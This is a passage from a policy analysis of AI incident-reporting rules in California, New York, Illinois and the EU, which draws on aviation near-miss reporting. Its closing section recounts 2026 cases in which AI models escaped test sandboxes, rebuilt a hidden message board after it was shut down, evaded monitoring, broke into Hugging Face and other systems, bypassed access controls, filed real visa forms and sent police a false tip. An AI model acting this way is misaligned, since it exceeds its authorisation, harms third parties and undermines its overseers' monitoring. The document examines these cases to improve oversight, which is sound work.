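The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced all of this with California's four kinds of critical safety incident. It dropped the threshold of 100 casualties but adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The change weakened the law on stolen model weights, because a developer can now wait to report a theft until someone is injured, whereas the original text required a report if the theft clearly raised the risk of disaster.

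The original test was better. It would have excluded the engineer with the wrong permissions, since that mistake shows no increased risk of disaster, and it would have covered the foreign intelligence service. Its drawback is that it would have required developers to judge the risk themselves, but California's deception clause already requires that.

New York kept its original deadline of 72 hours, which Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, call a marked departure from California's 15 days. California's 15 days start when the developer "discovers" the incident, so a company could argue that it discovered nothing until it had finished a long investigation. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

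Seventy-two hours may be too short to establish whether a false log entry was deception or a bug. But the first report needs only a few plain sentences, and the developer can amend it later, so reporting early has little downside. New York also added California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

Reports go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* says the reporting duty covers frontier developers of any revenue. But the penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original text. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under the clause on failures to report.

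New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Unlike California's, it includes a way to correct the list, because the new office's annual report must include any recommended changes to the law from 2028.

### Illinois and a federal alternative

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers the same four kinds of event. Developers must report an incident to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that it occurred. A company therefore can't argue, as it might in New York, that it was waiting for a formal determination.

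According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although many of its duties begin in 2028. The section on incident reports sets no later date, so the reporting duty should apply from the start of 2027.

From then on, a developer whose model is available across the United States may have to report the same event to three states. Because the definitions match, the developer could send all three the same short account. The 72-hour deadline will in practice replace California's 15-day one.

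All three states also allow for a developer to comply by following an equivalent federal rule. One candidate is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), a July bill by Representative Jay Obernolte. It lists the same four kinds of event but drops the injury condition from two, so any theft of weights or loss of control would count. Developers would report to an official in the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The bill would close the biggest gap in the state laws, but it would also cover every unauthorised access to weights, however trivial.

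### The EU's duty for general-purpose models

Under Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must track serious incidents, document them and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), newly released models must comply from 2 August 2025, and enforcement starts on 2 August 2026. The duty applies whether or not a system is high-risk, so the postponement of the high-risk rules does not affect it.

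Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system*, but Article 55 applies to providers of *models*. Suppose a firm builds a medical advice app on another company's model, and a patient dies after following its advice. The system has clearly malfunctioned, but the model's provider could argue that the model worked as documented and that the incident is the app developer's responsibility. The definition fits stolen weights even less well, because a thief can copy a model without any system malfunctioning.

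The European Commission mentions the Article 55 duty in its draft guidance on Article 73 but does not cover it there. Most of the detail is in Commitment 9 of the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. The Code is voluntary, and a provider that does not sign it can show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

#### How Commitment 9 adapts the definition

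Commitment 9 applies the test to the model instead of the system. A signatory must report harm if its model's involvement led to it, directly or indirectly, or if the signatory suspects with reasonable likelihood that it did. In the medical app case, the model's provider would have to report the death if the model's answer probably contributed to it, no matter who built the app.

Signatories must also look for such cases in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and tell users and other companies how to report incidents directly. California's large frontier developers only have to publish a description of how they identify critical safety incidents.

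The deadline for the first report runs from the day the provider learns that its model was involved. For the four harms in Article 3(49), the limits of two, ten and 15 days match those for high-risk systems. Commitment 9 also sets a five-day limit, absent from Article 73, for serious cybersecurity breaches. These include cyberattacks and the copying of weights by a thief or by the model itself, so signatories appear to be obliged to report stolen weights even if nobody has been hurt.

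However, the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority, so a provider could argue that a theft is not a "serious incident" until it leads to one of those four harms. The argument is weak for signatories, because it would leave the five-day limit with very little purpose, and the Code's preamble calls for an interpretation that serves the aim of reducing systemic risk. A company that has not signed could argue this with more confidence, since only the Act binds it. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered.

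The clause on rights is just as unclear. The European Commission has proposed counting only large-scale infringements for high-risk systems, but Commitment 9 contains no such limit. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could easily infringe somebody's privacy every day, and on a literal reading each case would need a report. Providers will presumably ignore isolated cases on the ground that the Code concerns systemic risk, but the Code doesn't specify how many cases would require a report.

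Commitment 9 has no equivalent of California's deception clause. If a model falsifies its logs but causes no harm or security breach, the provider does not have to report it as a serious incident, although a near miss can oblige it to reassess its own safety framework. A developer operating in both places would therefore report stolen weights only to the EU and a deceptive model only to California. SB 53 allows California officials to share reports with the federal government and state bodies but does not mention foreign authorities, so EU and California officials cannot count on learning what the other has been told.

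#### Follow-up reports

In the three American states, a developer that learns more after its first report may amend it. Signatories of the Code must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days after that. An incident counts as resolved once the provider has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks.

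Suppose a provider learns on 1 March that thieves have copied its weights. The first report is due by 6 March. If the provider files it on 6 March, updates are due by 3 April and 1 May. If it finishes its corrective measures on 10 May, it must send the final report by 9 July. The five-day limit is realistic because the root-cause analysis can wait for the later reports.

A company may still hesitate to report its own failure in writing. McGregor thinks liability is the main reason companies share so little. The preamble to the Code addresses this by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this principle to the way EU law treats reports of data breaches, but leaves open whether the principle will hold in practice. New York's law does not create a private right to sue over violations, and it lets a large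 developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

The table compares the state laws with Commitment 9. Of the three states, only California had its duty in force in December 2026.

| Trigger | Must harm have happened? | Deadline for first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California, New York and Illinois** | | | |
| Theft of weights, tampering with them or unauthorised access to them | Yes, death or bodily injury | California: 15 days; New York and Illinois: 72 hours | California: Office of Emergency Services; New York: office in the Department of Financial Services; Illinois: emergency management agency and attorney general |
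| Loss of control of a model | Yes, death or bodily injury | The same | The same |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Yes, probably more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | The same | The same |
| Deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No | The same | The same |
| Any of these events, if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Depends on the event | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
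| **EU Code of Practice, Commitment 9** | | | |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen weights | A breach, but apparently no injury | 5 days | The same |
| Death | Yes | 10 days | The same |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | Yes | 15 days | The same |

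## Reporting near misses and lesser incidents as well

Under most of the rules described so far, a company does not have to report a failure that hurt nobody. The main exceptions are California's deception clause and the five-day deadline for reporting security breaches in the EU's Code of Practice. Several groups of researchers want companies to report near misses and lesser incidents too, and their best evidence comes from aviation.

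### A near miss six weeks before a crash

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance as they approached Dulles Airport in Virginia. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Investigators found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

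The near miss had the same cause as the crash, so investigators could have studied that cause before anyone died. Near misses are much more common than disasters. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody, 18% did minor or temporary harm, and less than 1% did major harm. A rule that required reports only for major harm would have missed almost all of these incidents.

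Another estimate that Wei and Heim cite puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. The hospital study implies a ratio of less than five to one, so the figure depends on what people count and what they report. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI. Wei and Heim also cite research suggesting that fewer near misses lead to fewer accidents, but they don't test this themselves.

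For AI, the argument for reporting near misses works best where small and large failures have the same cause. Suppose a lift's software lets it start with the doors open, and a passenger steps back just in time. Article 73 doesn't require the manufacturer to report this, although the same software may run in a thousand other buildings. A near-miss rule would help here, but it would help less with the biological attacks that worry California's legislature, because a chatbot's everyday mistakes probably reveal little about how a model might help someone make a virus. Loss of control is probably more like the lift case, since a model that escapes from a badly secured test could later escape from a more important system.

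### How aviation collects its near misses

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), started a reporting programme five months after the crash. Within a year it asked NASA to run the system instead, because NASA doesn't police pilots. According to a NASA presentation, the FAA said it did this to protect reporters' anonymity and so "increase the flow of information".

The result was the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else can report an unsafe event or a hazard. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next:

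1. Two analysts read each report within five working days and decide how much attention it needs.
2. If it describes a hazard, they can send an alert, without names, to whoever has the power to fix it.
3. If they need more detail, they can phone the person who reported it.
4. They return the part of the form with the person's name on it, as proof of filing, and destroy the original report.
5. The most useful reports go into a public database with the identifying details removed.

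Pilots also have a selfish reason to report. The FAA will not fine a pilot or suspend their licence for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days and the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years. This waiver excludes crimes, accidents and cases that reveal incompetence, so it can cover a near miss but not a crash.

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days. More recent annual figures are far higher:

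| Year | Reports to ASRS, to the nearest thousand |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 90,000 |
| 2019 | 108,000 |
| 2020 | 66,000 |
| 2021 | 86,000 |
| 2022 | 96,000 |
| 2023 | 106,000 |

By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million reports, and NASA said that it was generally receiving more than 10,000 a month. These numbers are a poor measure of danger, because they can rise with more hazards, more flying or more honest reporting. Reports fell in 2020, presumably because the pandemic grounded so many flights, and when they recovered in 2023 NASA called the increase a sign of a "healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. Counts of AI near misses will have the same problem.

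Collecting near misses and lesser incidents brings in a large number of reports, most of them trivial, so ASRS relies on sorting. NASA has issued about 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. Some alerts concern small hazards. After one, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that marks a closed area, so that pilots would not mistake the area for a taxiway. The work is also affordable. According to General Aviation News (2025), NASA estimates that it takes about half an hour per report, or 50,000 hours a year. This is equivalent to about 25 full-time jobs.

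NASA also credits ASRS with considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential tasks at critical moments such as landing, and with an early role in collision-avoidance systems. But NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented. So although there is good evidence that ASRS finds hazards, the claim that it saves lives is mostly a reasonable inference.

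### What nine industries chose

Wei and Heim compare reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system by seven design choices.

| Choice | Options | What the nine industries suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning from failures, or holding companies to account | Few systems do both well, because people who fear a penalty say less |
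| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies or outsiders; a company, a regulator or a neutral body | Several groups usually hold different pieces of the information |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Most systems don't cover both safety and rights |
| How far the risk has developed | A hazard, a hazard exposed to the outside world, a near miss or actual harm | Near misses often go through the same system as harm |
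| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandates usually cover severe harm, while near-miss reporting is mostly voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Individuals who fear reprisals need protection; companies under a mandate usually report openly or in confidence |
| What follows a report | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Reports are of little use unless somebody investigates and acts on them |

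The design of a reporting system depends largely on its goal. A regulator that wants to punish companies needs names, a legal duty to report and a clear threshold. A body that wants to learn from incidents needs candour, so it has good reason to promise confidentiality and to have no power to punish. Wei and Heim suggest that a government that wants both may need two separate systems. The EU tries to do both with one system under its high-risk rules. The Commission wants early warning of problems, but the reports go to authorities that can penalise the provider.

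A neutral body may also be more willing than a regulator to receive many reports, because they can make a regulator look as if it has failed at its job. But a neutral body can't force anyone to fix anything. NASA can only send its alerts and hope that airports and the FAA respond.

Whatever the threshold, companies will exploit vague wording. American car makers had to hand over documents about safety defects, but unclear rules let them deny that the defects concerned safety. One of them later recalled cars for those same defects. Some states exempted stolen data from breach reporting if it was encrypted, and companies then did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. A law that required companies to report "near misses" without defining the term would invite the same behaviour,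 because a company can nearly always argue that nothing bad would have happened.

Confidentiality is often better than full anonymity. Fear of being identified is one of the main reasons people don't report, but investigators can't question someone who reports anonymously. ASRS addresses both problems by keeping the name until its analysts no longer need it, then removing it.

Copying the design of the ASRS does not ensure that companies will take part. The Federal Railroad Administration built a near-miss system on the same model and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

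### Mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports together

Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, conclude from this kind of experience that no single channel is enough. Their proposal for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, combines three:

- **Mandatory reports:** companies must report certain incidents, usually to a government agency.
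- **Voluntary reports:** individuals and organisations can report anything outside the mandate, under clear guidelines.
- **Citizen reports:** the public, journalists and watchdogs can report what they see, much as they already do to the AI Incident Database.

A central authority would set minimum requirements so that agencies in different sectors collect comparable data. An independent agency would investigate the most significant incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board does after a plane crash.

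Their strongest evidence against a purely voluntary system comes from hospitals. New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system received 176 reports from the state over a similar period. Different definitions may explain some of this sixty-fold gap, because the voluntary system collected "sentinel events", which involve death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

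The evidence from cars is weaker. Dixon and Frase note that the American road-safety regulator investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems between 2016 and 2021. After it ordered manufacturers to report such crashes, it recorded 522 in less than two years. The order surely helped, but 42 is the number of investigations and 522 the number of reports, and the number of cars with these systems was growing.

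ASRS is voluntary and still receives over 100,000 reports a year. It probably differs from the hospital figures because of who does the reporting. A hospital gains little by admitting a mistake, and a railway has to join a scheme before its staff can use it. A pilot can report alone, in half an hour, and gets protection in return. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots filed 4,695 of the 8,846 reports that NASA received.

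A version of ASRS for AI could not rely on immunity from licence suspension as an incentive, because engineers at AI companies have no licence for a regulator to suspend. They have to fear their employers instead. Wei and Heim add that labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, barely exist in the AI industry. The two also point out that AI companies compete in ways that discourage sharing, and that harm from general-purpose AI occurs in many industries rather than one.

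### Inside the frontier developers

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, focuses on the largest developers. Zaheed Kara wrote it in September 2026, after AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other companies' systems. He wants mandatory reporting of near misses, and of incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. He also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

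California's reporting duty already covers internal use, but mostly for incidents that cause harm, and a model used only inside a company has fewer chances to hurt anyone. Extending the duty to near misses would therefore make a large difference for internal use, where companies also run their most capable models, often with fewer safeguards.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, come at the problem from a different angle. They object that the state laws ask a company to decide whether an event shows increased catastrophic risk before it has to report, although finding that out is the purpose of the report. They would instead require reports of events likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks. These include:

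- model theft and loss of control, even if nobody is hurt;
- behaviour that nobody expected;
- signs of advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking;
- failures of a company's safety or security measures.

Their objection is right, but "unexpected" is no clearer than "near miss", and a company that wants to avoid reporting can claim it expected whatever happened. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency refine the list through rulemaking. The best rules would probably name observable facts, such as a model leaving its sandbox, using a password nobody had given it or switching off a log. An engineer can check these in an afternoon without guessing what might have happened.

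### Open models and agents

The Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University wants reporting rules to cover a wider range of AI systems. Its paper *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that thresholds based on computing power fail to account for agents, whose danger depends more on how much they can do alone, where they run and what tools they have. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that openly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The developer of an open model can't see such uses, so a reporting duty that applies only to developers wouldn't cover them.

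Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the companies that build and run agents. Evidence about how consumers complain supports this. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, people who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. Similarly, a person whose AI travel agent books the wrong flight will probably complain to the travel company.

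Matias and Zhang raise a further difficulty that aviation investigators don't have with flight recorders. Reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for results, can give the model an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and Matias and Zhang say that science has no reliable way to minimise this. If the main evidence about a near miss is the model's own account of what it did, investigators need independent logs too.

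Kara's proposal covers a few companies in depth, while Matias and Zhang's covers many thousands. The objection that there would be too many reports applies mostly to Matias and Zhang's. A dozen frontier developers might report a few hundred near misses a year, which a small office could read. All the businesses that run agents could together produce millions. It makes sense to require near-miss reports from the frontier developers and to start with a cheap, voluntary channel for everyone else.

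### Making light reports truly light

Even a dozen developers will complain about the burden, and fully investigating every near miss would waste time. The usual reply is to match the duty to the severity of the event. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written for Governor Newsom's working group on frontier models, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend asking for more supporting documents as incidents get worse. They also point out that a company has to report only when something goes wrong, so the cost should be lower than for most other rules.

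Arnold and Llerena add that most events don't need a fast report. Companies could send periodic summaries of lesser incidents, aggregated and anonymized, and short deadlines would apply only to emergencies. If engineers are still containing a problem, a one-line notice would be enough until they finish. Under such a scheme, a frontier developer might list its near misses every three months, with a short paragraph on each, and write a full report only if the authority asked for one.

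The cost to the government could be larger. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency will need billions of dollars over ten years to run its mandatory reporting system for cyber incidents. They think the benefits probably far exceed this cost. But that system covers a vast number of companies, so the estimate is more relevant to a mandate for every business that uses AI than to one for frontier developers.

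Duplicate reports could easily cancel out these savings. According to Wei and Heim, 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 requirements for reporting cyber incidents, some of which overlap. Three states now have nearly identical laws on frontier AI, and if each adds its own form for near misses, filling in the forms could take more work than the near misses justify.

A legal duty will not produce complete reporting either. Bommasani and colleagues note low compliance with some mandatory systems, including the one for adverse reactions to vaccines. Near misses are even easier to hide, because there is no victim to complain. A company that must report whatever it notices also has a reason to monitor less. Arnold and Llerena describe the same problem with risk assessments when companies must report the risks they find but don't have to look for them. Any duty to report near misses should therefore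 come with a minimum standard for monitoring.

### Liability and safe harbours

Fear of being sued is a harder problem than paperwork. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer said that disclosure mandates can backfire by producing information of little use, and that incident reports could expose companies to lawsuits. He prefers a narrower focus on critical incidents. The Future Society, a non-profit that supports reporting, replied that a well-designed system reduces the legal risk, because companies in court must show they acted reasonably.

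A near miss has no victim, so at first nobody can sue for damages, but the report can be used against the company after a later incident. If a company reports in March that its agent nearly wiped a customer's records, and in June the agent wipes another customer's, the March report is proof that the company knew about the fault. The report would hurt the company if it had done nothing since March, but would help if it had fixed the fault in April.

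The common proposal is a safe harbour, which protects a company from some legal consequences if it reports honestly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests protection from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. IAPS also suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join a voluntary scheme and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. Kara recommends testing safe harbours in pilots first, which seems wise given how little anyone knows about their effect on AI companies.

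Evidence from medicine is encouraging but limited. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports couldn't be used in court. Survey answers are weaker evidence than behaviour, and a physician deciding alone is in a different position from a company with a legal department. Wei and Heim also warn that firms afraid of litigation may keep fewer records. A safe harbour would do little about that without a separate duty to preserve evidence, which Kara also recommends.

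ASRS is only a partial model for AI. It waives the regulator's penalties but does not block lawsuits by injured people, and it relies on reporters being hard to identify among hundreds of thousands of pilots. There are so few frontier developers that readers could often identify the company even if its name were removed from a report. A sensible safe harbour for AI might keep a near-miss report out of court as evidence against the company, while leaving the underlying logs and witnesses available to anyone who was later hurt. It should not cover accidents or deliberate concealment. Otherwise, companies could report a problem to protect themselves and then leave it unfixed.

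### Trade secrets and the Frontier Model Forum's alternative

Companies also worry that reports will reveal trade secrets. This is a good reason to limit who can read the reports rather than to avoid writing them. Bommasani and colleagues argue that publishing information competitors already know does a company little harm, and that companies can give sensitive details only to the government, as long as it stores them securely. A useful near-miss report can usually explain what a model did, what stopped it and what the company changed without describing how the company trained the model. If the training itself caused the near miss, explaining it does conflict with protecting trade secrets, and only a confidential investigation is likely to find the cause.

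The companies themselves favor voluntary sharing. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates formal reports to an authority, which a specific event triggers, from the continuous exchange of safety information among companies, researchers and governments. The Forum would put most near misses in the second category. It argues that a broad reporting mandate would make important signals harder to find and companies more guarded with each other, especially if sharing a problem could trigger a duty to report it.

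The Forum's members have an interest in this conclusion because they would have to file the reports, but the argument has merit. The near-miss systems that Wei and Heim studied are mostly voluntary, and Wei and Heim also found that people stop sharing information when they expect a penalty. A rule that punished a company for telling a rival about a new way to bypass safeguards would be foolish.

The Frontier Model Forum's own scheme is a less convincing substitute. Since March 2025 its members have had an agreement to share information about flaws that could compromise a model, threats of unauthorised access or manipulation, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The agreement limits what recipients can do with the information, which protects intellectual property. The Forum says the first year led to concrete safety improvements, but it doesn't name one or say how many items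 its members shared. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) also found the details of the agreement's use unclear. In September 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the industry still had no formal process for reporting incidents, and that the White House's framework for AI had no public standard for doing so.

An agreement among six companies also leaves out most of the people who need a warning. Smaller developers, businesses that run agents and hospitals that buy AI software are not members, and the Forum is still exploring how to share information with governments. The airline whose crew missed the mountain in 1974 also had a voluntary system, but it warned only that airline's pilots. A voluntary channel for AI would be much more useful if a neutral body ran it, accepted reports from individual engineers as well as companies,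 and shared the lessons with everyone who uses the same kind of system.

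## How the definitions handled the incidents of 2026

In 2026, models from several AI companies escaped from tests and got into other people's systems. No deaths or injuries are known, so these incidents are a good way to compare the three views on what companies should report: only grave harm, a short list of danger events, or near misses as well.

### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company said it had told law enforcement but did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the agent had carried out tens of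 thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

OpenAI had been using a closed environment with limited internet access to test how well its models could hack. In a statement that DW quotes, the company said the models used substantial computing power to find a way onto the open internet, because this would help them solve the test problem. They then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. But OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an unreleased internal research model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

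There had been an earlier warning. In August, two OpenAI employees explained at a security conference that copies of the model had turned an internal software tool into a message board, where they passed results to each other. According to Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI found and closed the board, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days, and the renewed sharing eventually led to the breach. The monitoring system that should have caught this missed it, and the first useful clue came from an unrelated outage.

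Under a near-miss rule, OpenAI would have had something to report before the Hugging Face breach. A report probably would not have prevented the breach, since the model rebuilt the board in less time than even New York's 72-hour deadline allows. But it might have led other developers to check their own tests.

The OECD's monitor classed the breach as an AI incident because it disrupted critical infrastructure, according to the entry *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). This explanation, written by a language model, is weak because a website for sharing models is hard to count as critical infrastructure. Harm to property would have been a better ground. According to a second OECD entry, also machine-written, the models breached four other platforms as well.

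### California's threshold

GovAI notes that California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. They were probably right under the wording of SB 53. Nobody was injured, so the clauses on stolen weights and loss of control do not apply, and nothing suggests that the damage was close to $1 billion.

It is less clear whether the deception clause applies, because it requires no harm. The models clearly got around OpenAI's controls, but the clause applies only if a model deceives its developer to do so. Küsters reports that concealment was not the main problem. In parts of their written reasoning, the models seem to have recognised that their actions were illegitimate, but OpenAI could not pick out such passages among millions of test runs. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception would not have exempted OpenAI, since this test measured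 hacking.

So the breach may have fallen outside the clause because the models were fairly open about what they were doing. This is a bad result, because a model that breaks out of a test and into another company is dangerous whether or not it lies about what it did.

The original text of New York's RAISE Act would probably have handled the breach better, because it covered models that acted on their own and clearly raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. New York and Illinois now use California's definition. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found at the end of November that no breakout had clearly met that definition. Representative Obernolte's federal bill drops the injury condition, so it would cover such a breach if the breach counts as a loss of control.

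### Whether EU law required a report

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the breach, but lawyers and analysts disagree about whether it had to. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Küsters thinks it probably fell outside the reporting duty. Whether OpenAI had to report the breach depends on how serious the harm was and whether the AI Act covers the test.

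The breach does not fit well into any of the Act's four kinds of serious harm. Fischer and Presta note that it did not lead to death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The European Commission has said in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI had nonetheless promised to report more than the Act clearly requires, because it had signed the Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

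Küsters argues that Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. The duty to report under Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. OpenAI's research model was not on the market, but GPT-5.6 Sol was. DIGITAL SME, a trade body for small European technology firms, points out that the provider of GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had a duty to report serious incidents.

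That GPT-5.6 Sol was involved is a good reason to think Bastians and Herbosch are right about this breach, but its involvement was a matter of luck. If OpenAI had run the same test with only the research model, Hugging Face would have suffered the same break-in, and OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not apply. Companies test their most capable models before release, so the duty could disappear just when the risk is greatest. Küsters contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators cover test flights as well as certified operations.

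OpenAI probably owed a report under the Code. Under the Act alone, the question is open, and the AI Office may soon have to answer it. The Commission is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). Among other things, the Office is asking about security, including whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

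Since August, according to The Next Web, the Commission has been able to fine providers that break the main rules or supply incomplete information. A fine can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's yearly global turnover, whichever is greater.

### Anthropic's visa applications and false police tip

The incidents at Anthropic that interest the AI Office became public on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported that a review of old test transcripts had found three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. The analysis of the Hugging Face incident also applies to these cases, which were real break-ins with no known injuries.

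A later disclosure by Anthropic is a better test of where to set the threshold, because the events were minor. On 9 October, the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Some of its models had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, or used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic said these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

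*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It sent one incomplete application in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the State Department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

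In July, another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic didn't notice until late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay.

None of the harm-based definitions clearly covers either case. The visa applications caused no injury or damage, so even under the OECD's broad terms they look more like a near miss than an incident. The false tip is more serious, because it could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. But it would not count as a serious incident in the EU unless it did grave harm. California's deception clause does not apply, since the model misled the police rather than its developer.

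I would not want a company to investigate 20 unprocessed forms as if they were a plane crash.

But a short notice would have taken Anthropic very little effort, and the State Department would have wanted to know that a model was filing fake applications through the department's public website.

### Whether any of this was post-deployment

Most of these events happened before deployment in the usual sense. OpenAI was running an internal test when its models broke into Hugging Face, although one of the models was already available to customers. Anthropic's cases came from evaluations and from its internal use of Claude, and the visa applications came from a model being tested.

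The clearest example is from September, when an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI took this seriously enough to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). But the EU's exemption for work before release would probably apply, because the model was still in research. In California, OpenAI would have had to report the event only if it injured someone or involved the kind of deception that SB 53 describes.

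Internal use is harder to classify. A company that uses its own model for everyday work has deployed it in the ordinary sense, even if no customer can buy it. The EU's exemption ends when a model is placed on the market or "put into service", and a company's own use of the model in the EU could count as putting it into service. California's SB 53 avoids this problem by covering internal use.

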